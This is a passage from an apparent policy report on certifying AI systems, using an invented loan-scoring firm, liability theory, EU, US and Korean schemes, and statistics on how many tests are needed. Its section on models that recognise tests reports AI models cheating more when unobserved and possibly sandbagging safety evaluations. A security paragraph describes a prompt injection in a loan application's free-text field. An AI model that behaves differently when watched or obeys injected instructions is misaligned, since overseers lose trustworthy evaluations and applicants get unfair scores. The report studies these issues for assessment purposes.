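The Texas oil and gas industry provides evidence for this. The American Economic Association describes a 2001 law that made drillers buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, with premiums that depended partly on a driller's safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental results improved substantially after the law. Small firms also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

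The result fits the theory, but Texas required insurance, not a certificate. An insurer can look up a driller's past spills, whereas a new AI firm has no such record. A leaking well is also easier to detect than a wrongful refusal. The study also found that part of the market moved to bigger companies, as supporters of small firms fear. That shift probably helped the environment, but it would not be an improvement in a market where the small firms had the better products.

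The problem also depends more on whether a firm can pay for the harm it causes than on its size. A small firm that scores 50 loans a month may be able to pay for all its mistakes, while a large company that scores millions of applicants may not. Shavell's survey lists other remedies besides prior checks, including minimum asset requirements, criminal liability and vicarious liability, which makes somebody with control over the firm pay in its place. A minimum asset requirement could shut the invented firm out of the market. Vicarious liability would fall on the bank, which has money and chooses the cut-off score, and would give it a reason to demand tests before buying. But this would help little if applicants don't sue the bank either.

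Inability to pay for an assessment is a poor reason to exempt a firm from it, though a lighter check can be justified when the potential for harm is small. A government that wants small firms in the market can instead help them pay for the assessment, as Korea's Act allows.

Shavell's model does not determine who should confirm that a firm meets the standard. Under the EU's internal control procedure, firms must already meet a standard in advance, but they assess themselves. A firm with few assets, however, has little to lose from a fine for a careless self-assessment, just as it does from damages. The threat of a ban on sales is a better deterrent, provided someone discovers the fault.

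### The case against compulsion

The most immediate objection to requiring a certificate is delay. In 2026, the US government drafted a review process for advanced AI models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order allowed 30. If the invented firm had no income during the wait, 14 days would cost it €70,000 and 90 days €450,000. A legal deadline for the assessor would limit this cost, but an assessor that ran out of time would have to either pass a system it hadn't finished testing or refuse one that may be safe.

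Requiring a certificate may also entrench large companies. In a comment to NTIA, the AI company Generally Intelligent argued that licensing at such an early stage would make it much harder for smaller companies to enter the market, and that other policies could achieve the same goals. The evidence on how often certification has kept firms out comes from older schemes.

Another reply is theoretical. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) point out that courts make errors, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and deters firms from entering the market. Safety standards can then increase activity, if firms that comply face lower damages or none. But Shavell notes that compliance with regulation does not generally shield a company from liability. Such a shield would also help some firms more than others. The maker of software that misreads X-rays might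 fear lawsuits from patients and welcome it, while a loan-scoring firm whose victims rarely sue would gain little.

Another objection is that a compulsory scheme could lock in standards too early. The EU's late standards show that specifying good AI is hard, and the first attempt at a fairness requirement could be wrong. ITIF proposes measurable outcomes for Korea, which would avoid writing today's methods into law. The national standards institute would design the test protocols, and the AI Safety Research Institute would test systems already in use. But somebody would still have to decide, for instance, how far error rates may differ between groups, and could choose badly.

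Voluntary schemes also need written requirements, which can be wrong in the same way, but a firm can ignore a bad voluntary standard. This is a good reason to require certification only for a few uses where the harm is serious and the measures are reasonably well understood. NTIA considered it impractical to require certification for all AI systems.

### The case against voluntary schemes

The obvious weakness of a voluntary scheme is that the worst firms can stay out. Its supporters can reply that a missing certificate is informative. If good firms can get certified cheaply, banks will wonder why a supplier hasn't, and all but the worst will apply. NTIA expects a voluntary scheme to encourage competition on trustworthiness if it is rigorous and independent.

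Voluntary certification works only if buyers care about what the certificate covers. Banks have little reason to ask about wrongful refusals, so a supplier could leave its treatment of refused applicants uncertified and lose few sales.

A lax scheme can attract bad firms, which is worse than leaving them out. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications*, studied TRUSTe, a company that issued privacy seals to websites. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites, the safety-rating service SiteAdvisor judged 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Apparently, the sites that most needed to look trustworthy had the most reason to get an easily obtained seal.

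TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change something first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not why its certified sites scored worse. A better defence might be that the seal concerned privacy while SiteAdvisor rated safety more broadly, although a visitor who saw a "trust" seal could hardly be expected to know this. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study is evidence against weak checks more than against voluntary ones, because Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements.

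For loan scoring, this suggests making some checks voluntary and others mandatory. Banks can demand proof of accuracy themselves, so a voluntary certificate may be enough for that. Lawmakers have more reason to require checks for wrongful refusals and differences between groups, because buyers and lawsuits put little pressure on suppliers to address these problems. Giving certified services preference in public purchasing can help a market for assessments develop, but it doesn't protect the customers of a private bank whose supplier has no interest in public contracts.

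### A voluntary framework in practice: US frontier models

The United States has recently tried a voluntary check on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

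Under the order, developers may ask whether a model qualifies. They may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the order still creates a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

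Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos and its publicly available version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the whole public lost access until 1 July. The legal basis was doubtful. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls the export rules a "strained fit", partly because in May 2025 the government had withdrawn the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

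On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not think this process should become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic.

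Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner wrote the Center for American Progress piece as well, so the two are not independent opinions. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of US politics, reached the same view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI's motives can only be inferred, but a company that has just watched the government take a competitor's product off the market can't safely treat a request as optional.

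Under this arrangement, developers have to wait for permission, which is the main drawback of compulsion, but they don't get its main advantage, a known requirement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the framework in August but kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit to obtain information about it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Developers can't prepare for requirements they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies equally. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could use its control over releases to extract concessions from the laboratories.

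The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to block a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to block such models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This seems better than calling the scheme voluntary, because a company would know the consequences of refusing and could challenge them. Korea's certification clause is much weaker, but businesses can at least read in the Act what they risk by ignoring the clause.

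The US framework is only partly comparable to rules for high-impact services, because it tests what a model can do, whoever uses it, while high-impact rules concern a particular use. Korean law covers the two separately. Article 32 imposes duties for systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Articles 33 to 35 impose duties for high-impact uses.

Shavell's factors also give different results for frontier models. In an extension of the 1983 model to risks that only the regulator knows about, prior standards are better if the danger is much greater than firms believe. The NSA may well know of weaknesses in government networks that it can't reveal to a laboratory. A financial regulator has no comparable secret about loan applicants, so it can't use that reason to keep its test secret. Ability to pay also differs, because a cyberattack on a power grid could cause more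 damage than even a very large AI company could pay for. Only a few companies build frontier models, so checking all of them costs far less than checking every firm that sells a loan score.

The two kinds of control can still affect the same product. If the invented firm had built its service on Fable, it would have lost the model for 19 days in June. That would have cost it €95,000 if its income had stopped as well. It could have switched to another model, but its scores might have changed. A bank could not have used clearance under the US framework to judge whether those scores were fair, because the government's test concerns cyberattacks.

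## What does an assessor examine?

To find out whether a loan score is accurate and fair, an assessor has to examine the scoring service in the use the firm is selling it for. The assessor can read the firm's documents, repeat the firm's tests or run new ones. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, draw a similar line between "controls", which concern documents, procedures and safeguards, and "testing", which measures how a system behaves. They consider both necessary, because controls establish who is responsible and tests provide evidence that the system works. The methods need different amounts of access:

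| Method | What the assessor needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | The files, and staff to interview | Missing tests, contradictions, a vague purpose | False claims that are consistent with each other |
| Repeating the firm's tests | The test data, the test software and the exact version of the service | Results that are wrong or that nobody can reproduce | Anything the firm didn't think of testing |
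| Running new tests | A connection to the service, and loan records the firm has never seen | Faults the firm overlooked or left out | Rare faults, and causes inside the model |

Firms may resist giving this access. Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, a notified body can see the training and test data where relevant, but it can demand the model itself only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Loan scoring doesn't go through this procedure, so its assessor gets whatever access the contract with the firm allows.

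### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose the invented firm wants a certificate for its loan score and hires an independent assessor.

#### Purpose and risks

The firm first gives the assessor a description of the system's intended use, for example scoring consumer loans of up to €20,000 for adults living in Austria, with a loan officer making each decision. The assessor checks whether the description is exact enough to tell which applicants it covers, and whether the firm's contracts and advertising promise more. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, adds that the description should explain how to draw test cases, so that an outsider can repeat the test. One of the typical mistakes from their audits is training and testing a system only on data from Germany,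 Austria and Switzerland when it is meant for all of Europe.

The risk file lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, what the firm has done about it, and the minimum performance it considers acceptable. The assessor looks for omissions, such as the recent immigrants with short credit histories, and then checks that the countermeasures exist. The dates in the file matter too, because a firm that sets its minimum accuracy after seeing its results can make sure it passes. Schweighofer and colleagues have met developers who had not properly considered the consequences of a wrong prediction or the possibility that users might try to manipulate the system.

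#### Data

The firm tells the assessor where its loan records came from and how it cleaned them, and ideally hands over the records too. It used past loans to write its instructions to the laboratory's model, to convert the model's answers into scores and to test the result, though it did not train a model itself. The assessor compares the test records with the intended use and checks that the firm kept them separate from the records used for development.

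If the bank didn't keep its test data separate from its training data, the test results will look better than they should. This fault is called data leakage. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia on 112,120 X-ray images from 30,805 patients. They split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training data and the data used to check the model, and the model learned to recognise individual patients. When the researchers later kept each patient's images together, the model performed worse. The same could happen with borrowers who have taken out several loans. Data also leaks when a model uses information the bank wouldn't have when it makes its decision, such as the number of payment reminders a borrower received.

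The firm can also spoil a test by adjusting its instructions until the results improve. Schweighofer and colleagues say the development team should not be able to inspect the test data. In a company of 12, the person who writes the instructions may well also run the tests, so an assessor with fresh loan records is especially useful there.

#### Accuracy and errors by group

The firm hands over its results and the means to reproduce them. The assessor repeats the tests, runs the system on new records, and checks whether the results exceed the minimum by more than chance could explain, a margin that depends on the number of cases. A poorly chosen measure can mislead. If 95% of borrowers repay, a system that recommends approving everyone is right 95% of the time but is useless to the bank.

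Wrongful refusals are much harder to measure without repayment records. The assessor could ask the bank to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see how many repay, but this would cost the bank money and take months or years. Using records of refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere would be cheaper, but those applicants are probably less representative. If neither option is available, the certificate should state that nobody has measured wrongful refusals.

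To compare errors across groups, the assessor needs separate results for each group. In a made-up example, 1,000 applicants would all repay their loans, but the score rejects 90 of the 900 with long credit histories and 40 of the 100 with short ones. The overall error rate is 13%, but it is 10% for the first group and 40% for the second. The measured accuracy also depends on how the assessor draws the sample. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a factory where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% red. An inspection system that classifies every blue part correctly and every red one wrongly can reach 80% accuracy on a random sample, but would reach only 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

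The firm may not know which applicants belong to which group. A loan application usually includes the applicant's age, but it may not include ethnic origin or disability. The assessor can estimate some of these characteristics from other data, but the estimates add errors to the comparison.

#### Robustness and security

To show that its service is robust, the firm provides its stress test results and its plan for detecting changes in its applicants. The assessor can submit the same application several times, then vary the date format or reword the job title, and check whether the score changes. Buscemi and colleagues also list more demanding methods, such as deliberately causing failures under realistic operating conditions. For instance, if the laboratory's model stops responding, the service should pass the application to a person rather than return a default score. Slower changes are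 easier to overlook. In a recession, income may become a weaker predictor of repayment without triggering an error message.

For security, the firm hands over an analysis of likely attacks and its rules on who can access what. The assessor then tries some attacks. For example, an applicant might type an instruction into a free-text field telling the model to give the highest score. The cloud operator's security controls are unlikely to stop this, because the instruction arrives as part of an ordinary application.

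#### Oversight, logs and instructions

The firm can show how its screen presents a score and how a loan officer overrides it, but it doesn't employ the loan officers. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for human oversight, including whether a person can take over at any time and whether the system keeps tamper-evident logs. All seven are controls rather than tests, so an assessor who used only this list could confirm that the override works without finding out whether anybody uses it. With the bank's cooperation, the assessor could learn more by mixing some obviously wrong scores into a training exercise and counting how many the officers catch.

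To check the logs, the assessor can pick a past case and try to reconstruct it from the input, the firm's instructions, the version of the model, the score and the officer's decision. This will fail if the firm never recorded which version of the laboratory's model it used. Schweighofer and colleagues also found systems that kept no record of when they switched to their fallback, which makes errors hard to trace.

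The firm tells the bank about the limits of the score mainly through the instructions for use, which *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes as a duty of providers under EU law. The assessor compares these instructions with the test results. If the score is much less reliable for people with short credit histories, the instructions should include a prominent warning. They also become misleading if the firm adds a new type of loan to them without new tests.

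Finally, the assessor compares the findings with each requirement, then issues the certificate, asks for corrections or refuses certification. To be useful to a bank, the certificate should name the version of the service, its intended use and anything the assessor did not test.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

The firm might offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard published in December 2023. Buscemi and colleagues, for example, use one clause of the standard to check whether an organisation has defined and documented who oversees its AI. A certified firm is more likely to have the risk file and keep it up to date, so the product assessor may need less time to find the relevant information.

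Suppose, however, that the firm's procedure requires it to compare error rates between groups and get a manager's signature before each release. The comparison shows the error rates of 10% and 40% from the example above, and the manager signs. The management-system auditor finds complete records showing that the firm followed its procedure. A good auditor might question the decision, but the standard sets no maximum for the difference between groups.

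An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish conformity with the EU AI Act. The Act's requirements apply to each high-risk system, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a technical specification for individual systems. It is also not a harmonised standard, so it gives no presumption of conformity. The European standards bodies are writing a separate standard for the Act even for quality management, where the overlap is greatest. A certified firm will probably have less work left on its EU file, but it still has to examine its own product and sign the declaration.

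### A self-assessment of emotion recognition

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* is a rare published account of an assessment with measured results. Researchers in Graz, Austria, examined software that recognises emotions in faces, a use that Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk. The software is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam captures the viewer's face and the plot of a film changes with the emotion the software detects.

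The researchers used Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor collects evidence for each criterion and uses it to argue that the system meets the requirement. In an earlier attempt, the researchers could only list the faults, because nobody was still developing the original software. This time they rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They covered only reliability and fairness, leaving out other medium-risk areas for lack of time.

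The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. Its documentation did not show how low its confidence was. Technical tests measured it at about 27%, where 25% would mean no preference among the four emotions. The training images had no information on race, age or gender, so the researchers could not check fairness. They estimated these characteristics with another AI tool, FairFace, and found that most of the faces were white.

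They then made the following changes:

- a larger network, with over 300,000 adjustable parameters where the old one had about 1,700
- a training method that gives more weight to emotions with few examples
- a third collection of images, which brought the total to 23,630
- altered copies of the images that imitate bad light, blur, hair and head coverings
- a label for gender, race and age group on each image

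| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy, a measure of uncertainty (at most 1.39 for four options) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | no labels | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy for white, Asian and African-American faces | no labels | nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people under 70 and people of 70 or over | no labels | over 68% and 45.61% |
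| Accuracy on blurred images | not reported | 54.89% |

The researchers concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. It is probably better, but the two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from validation data, which developers use while building a model, and the second from a test on the new collection of images. The model's higher confidence may also be a problem. If 78.7% is the average over all predictions, the model is now overconfident by about ten percentage points, because it is right only 68% of the time. Buscemi and colleagues include a check that compares a model's confidence with its actual performance.

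The fairness result is harder to accept, because accuracy was more than 20 points lower for people aged 70 or over than for younger people. The researchers did not correct this because they found no more images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They say that for other uses the problem would have to be solved before certification. A loan-scoring firm, for example, could hardly argue that older people are outside its main audience, since banks lend to pensioners too. The paper also gives no reason for its 60% minimum accuracy, or for accepting a gap of 7.85 points between racial groups. Developers who assess their own system can choose thresholds that it passes, and an independent assessor would at least have asked for reasons.

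The researchers acknowledge that the exercise falls short of a conformity assessment under the Act and that the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. A provider would still have to meet the Act's organisational requirements and check that the use is legal, because the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes. The catalogue also relies mainly on documentation, as the researchers note, and an assessor who had only read the documents would not have found the 27%.

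### Product-level schemes in Austria and Korea

TÜV AUSTRIA already sells a certificate for individual AI systems, called Trusted AI. It developed the certificate with a university and a research centre through a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI. The functional criteria cover a system's life from the definition of the task through data, model development and testing to operation, failures and documentation. Under the main principle, the developer defines the intended use and a minimum performance, and a statistical test on independently drawn cases must then show that the system exceeds that minimum. TÜV AUSTRIA lists 12 categories for functional requirements, 21 for software security, 9 for ethics and 14 for data protection. After checking the list of requirements, the auditors read documents and interview staff, then inspect the model and its data and look for ways to manipulate it. The company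 returns every year and requires a new certification after three years.

According to TÜV AUSTRIA, the process takes three to four months from the order to the certificate. The invented firm would spend €200,000 to €267,000 of investors' money in that time. But the scheme is voluntary, so the firm could keep selling its score and lose only customers who insist on waiting for the certificate.

It might not qualify, though, because the firm's score relies on a laboratory's general-purpose model and TÜV AUSTRIA limits the scheme to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether the borrower repaid. The white paper describes the groups of criteria, but *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the public has no access to the full catalogue, so other auditors can't apply it directly. A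 bank can learn what kinds of things TÜV AUSTRIA checked, but not the exact requirements for passing.

APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release for the scheme, tells companies that they don't have to wait for the European standards. This is true if a company wants an outside opinion on its product. But Schweighofer and colleagues make clear that the scheme isn't accredited and isn't the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires, although they expect it to meet the coming standards.

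The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) issues CAT, Korea's best-known voluntary certificate. It has also written a guidebook for developing trustworthy AI. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, has matched the guidebook's 67 verification items to its own risk framework. A small firm can use these items to prepare, but because the guidebook is meant for development, the certifier may not test against the same list.

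CAT certificates can cover an AI model or the way an organisation manages its AI. Yun (2026), in *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI 'Mideum K 2.5 Pro'*, reports that the telecoms company KT received one for a language model with 32 billion parameters, which it sells for customer service and other business tasks. Digital Today reports that the Gyeonggi provincial government received another for its management of AI, which the association judged against ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on how organisations govern AI. If the invented firm built its score on KT's model, it could truthfully advertise a certified model, even if nobody had tested that model on loan applicants. Yun gives the model's results on public benchmarks but none from the certification.

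For loan scoring, Korea's financial authorities have come closer to a proper product check. In April 2023, the Financial Services Commission (FSC) introduced a verification system for AI models at credit bureaus, the companies that rate borrowers for lenders. The FSC's announcement (2023) lists four subjects: the management of credit data, the choice of algorithms and variables, the statistical significance of the model, and how well the bureau can explain its model and results to consumers. These subjects suit a loan score much better than a general AI certificate does. But statistical significance is a weak requirement if it only means that a score predicts better than chance, and the announcement doesn't mention a minimum performance or differences between groups.

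A newer Korean framework does include fairness. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026) describes ten items for AI at financial companies, among them data quality, bias, explanations to users, ways for users to object, and the validation of models and data from outside suppliers. The Financial Security Institute planned trials for the second half of 2026 and a launch in 2027, so no results are available yet. It is considering whether the framework could serve as verification and certification under the AI Basic Act.

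### When the model belongs to another company

In the hypothetical firm's service, the laboratory's model influences the score most, but the firm can hand over only its own instructions, its method for converting answers into scores, and its test results. It can't show how many recent immigrants appear in the model's training data or what the laboratory did to correct bias.

Good paperwork can hide this gap. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for checking hiring software against the EU AI Act. One is whether the provider updates its documentation when it integrates components from other companies. The Act requires a description of how a system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems. The firm could meet both points by naming the model and describing the connection, without knowing anything about how the laboratory built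 the model.

EU law gives the firm some help. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a component's supplier to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to provide documentation, including the type and origin of the training data, to companies that build on them. This is better than the contract clause a small Korean firm has to negotiate for itself. However, a general statement that the data came from public websites and licensed sources isn't enough for an assessor to determine whether the model treats immigrants fairly.

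The assessor can instead test the whole service as a closed box, as US agencies can. The assessor sends in applications with known outcomes, compares the errors between groups, and changes one detail at a time to see what affects the score. This test is arguably more relevant to the loan applicant than the training records, because the loan depends on the score, whatever data the laboratory used. If the errors differ between groups, the firm can correct its own instructions or the conversion, or choose another model, even if it never learns the cause.

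Old loan records are a poor test of a recent model, though. If a model was trained on news up to 2026, its training data may include the 2025 bankruptcy of an applicant's employer. Some of its apparent skill on loans from 2024 would then be hindsight, a form of data leakage that the firm can't rule out without knowing the training data. Public loan records have a similar problem, since the laboratory may have trained the model on them. The safest test uses private records from after the model's training, but recent borrowers have had little time to default. The assessor may therefore have to issue a short-term certificate based on early missed payments and check again a year later.

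A model with downloadable weights would remove part of the difficulty, because the firm could keep one fixed version and the assessor could run it without the laboratory's permission. The training data would usually still be unknown, so the hindsight problem would remain.

Whether closed-box testing is enough depends on how often the situations that matter occur. A lender processes thousands of applications, so an assessor can collect plenty of cases, including some from small groups. Software that helps control a power grid might face its most dangerous situation once in ten years, so an assessor has a much better reason to refuse it a certificate unless the model's maker opens its records.

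## How much testing is enough?

An assessor who sends test applications to the loan-scoring service has to decide when to stop. Each further test might expose a fault, but it costs money and can delay the launch. Statistical methods can give the minimum number of tests needed for a chosen level of confidence, but only if the tests meet demanding conditions.

### Counting tests without a failure

The assessor first has to define a failure. A default by a borrower with a good score doesn't count, because even an excellent score only estimates risk. A service clearly fails if it changes an approval to a refusal because the applicant wrote "nurse (registered)" instead of "registered nurse". A sound service should almost never do this, and the assessor can detect it without waiting years to see whether a loan is repaid.

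Call the failure rate *p*. One randomly chosen test shows no failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all show none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants that probability to be at most 5% for a service that fails at rate *p* or more. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is roughly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

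| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Here, 95% confidence means that a service with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests at most one time in 20. The chance that a service that passed is good also depends on how many bad services apply, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The 95% level is a convention, and 99% confidence would take 459 tests.

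A rule of no failures can reject good services. A service with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests. If the assessor allows one failure, keeping the same protection against bad services requires 473 tests, and the good service's chance of rejection falls to about 8%. The assessor must choose the rule in advance, because starting with 299 tests and extending to 473 only after a failure would pass a service with a 1% failure rate 7.6% of the time.

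#### Ten groups of applicants

A service can have a low overall failure rate but a high one in a small group, so an authority might require a rate below 1% in each of ten groups. That takes 10 × 299 = 2,990 tests. If the assessor issues the certificate only when all ten groups pass, a service with even one bad group has at most a 5% chance of getting it. But if the certificate reports the groups separately, the chance that at least one of the ten statements is wrong could be as high as 40%. Reducing that to 5% takes 528 tests per group, or 5,280 in total.

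Good services are much more likely to fail under this requirement. One that fails 0.1% of the time in every group would pass in all ten groups only 5% of the time, because a single failure in any group disqualifies it. With 773 tests per group and up to three failures allowed in each, it would pass 92% of the time. That would take 7,730 tests in total, about 26 times as many as for one overall limit.

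Finding enough cases can be harder than running the tests. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, it takes about 14,950 random applications to find 299 of its members. A lender that receives 500 applications a month would need two and a half years to collect that many. The assessor can instead search specifically for members of the group, or borrow records from other lenders whose applicants are similar enough.

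Common errors need a different calculation. In the earlier example, the score led to wrongful refusals for 10% of 900 people with long credit histories and 40% of 100 with short ones. The margins of error are about 2 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is clearly real. A smaller gap would be harder to establish. To measure a difference between two groups to within 2 points when both have error rates near 10%, the assessor needs about 1,730 cases from each.

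### When the calculation fails

All these numbers assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the assessor rewords each of 30 applications ten times to produce 300 tests. If failures depend far more on the application than on its wording, the assessor learns about as much as from 30 tests. Thirty tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. And if the assessor types every application in full sentences while real applicants upload blurred scans, the assessor learns little about how the service handles scans.

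The assessor must also know which applicants would repay, and nobody knows this for refused borrowers unless the bank lends to some of them as an experiment. With loans to 300 randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off, the assessor could estimate the share who repay to within about five percentage points. But if 30% of them defaulted at an average loss of €3,000, the experiment would cost the bank €270,000, less the interest from those who repaid. Without such data, the assessor cannot tell how many refusals were wrong, however many test applications it submits.

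A test result can also become outdated even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the service fails for 10% of recent immigrants and 0.2% of everyone else. If recent immigrants make up 5% of applicants, the overall failure rate is about 0.7%, within a limit of 1%. If the bank opens branches in new districts and recent immigrants grow to 20% of applicants, the rate rises to about 2.2%. Detecting this increase requires monitoring after launch.

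#### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models notice that they may be in a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's account of findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that announcement, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

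A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would in real use. The evidence on behaviour is more limited. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

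Anthropic's own audits linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

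A larger sample doesn't help when a system behaves differently in tests than in real use. If it cheats in 7% of tests and 34% of real tasks, another 10,000 tests will only measure the 7% more precisely. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments, so that a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Neither approach has solved the problem. After testing two earlier Anthropic models for sabotage of safety research, AISI wrote that it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

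Loan scoring is probably one of the easier cases to test realistically. The model receives one application at a time, so an assessor can mix real past applications, in the usual format, into the day's ordinary traffic and leave few clues that they are a test. An AI agent that runs part of a hospital's administration can examine its surroundings and may detect that the patients' names are invented or that nobody answers its emails.

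### A failure limit borrowed from aviation

The formula for the number of tests needs a value for *p*, and Korean law, the EU AI Act and the US federal memo don't set one. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose to fill this gap with a procedure modelled on aircraft certification. Aviation authorities accept a probability of catastrophic failure of no more than one in a billion per flight hour for functions such as flight control. The proposal has two stages:

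1. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and an operating domain, meaning the range of inputs the system must handle.
2. The developer uses two statistical methods, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability. The system gets its certificate only if this bound is within the limit.

The first stage is a political decision. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which also allows some accidents in exchange for mobility. They argue that the authority should publish the limit beforehand, so that the people affected can contest it and the developer can't choose one that its own system happens to meet.

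Confirming a limit as strict as aviation's just by counting failures would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. The second stage therefore has to use a modest number of tests to estimate how often rare failures occur.

#### How RoMA works

Levy and Katz designed the method in *RoMA* (2021) for neural networks that sort inputs into categories. It needs only the network's confidence in each possible answer, not access to the network's internals. The steps for a picture of a cat are as follows.

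1. Make many copies of the picture, for example 1,000, each with a small random disturbance such as a scratched lens might cause.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer, such as "dog".
3. Check whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation (Box-Cox) and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
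4. Use the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, the values average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the network should stay below it about 96% of the time. The curve is useful because it also gives an estimate for thresholds that no copy in the sample reached.

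Levy and Katz tried this on a network that sorts small colour images into ten categories. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images produced a bell curve without the transformation. With it, the method gave a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. The estimated chance of a confident error ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats, which is a good reason to set limits by category. These figures are averages that leave out the images for which the method gave no result, and those images may not be typical.

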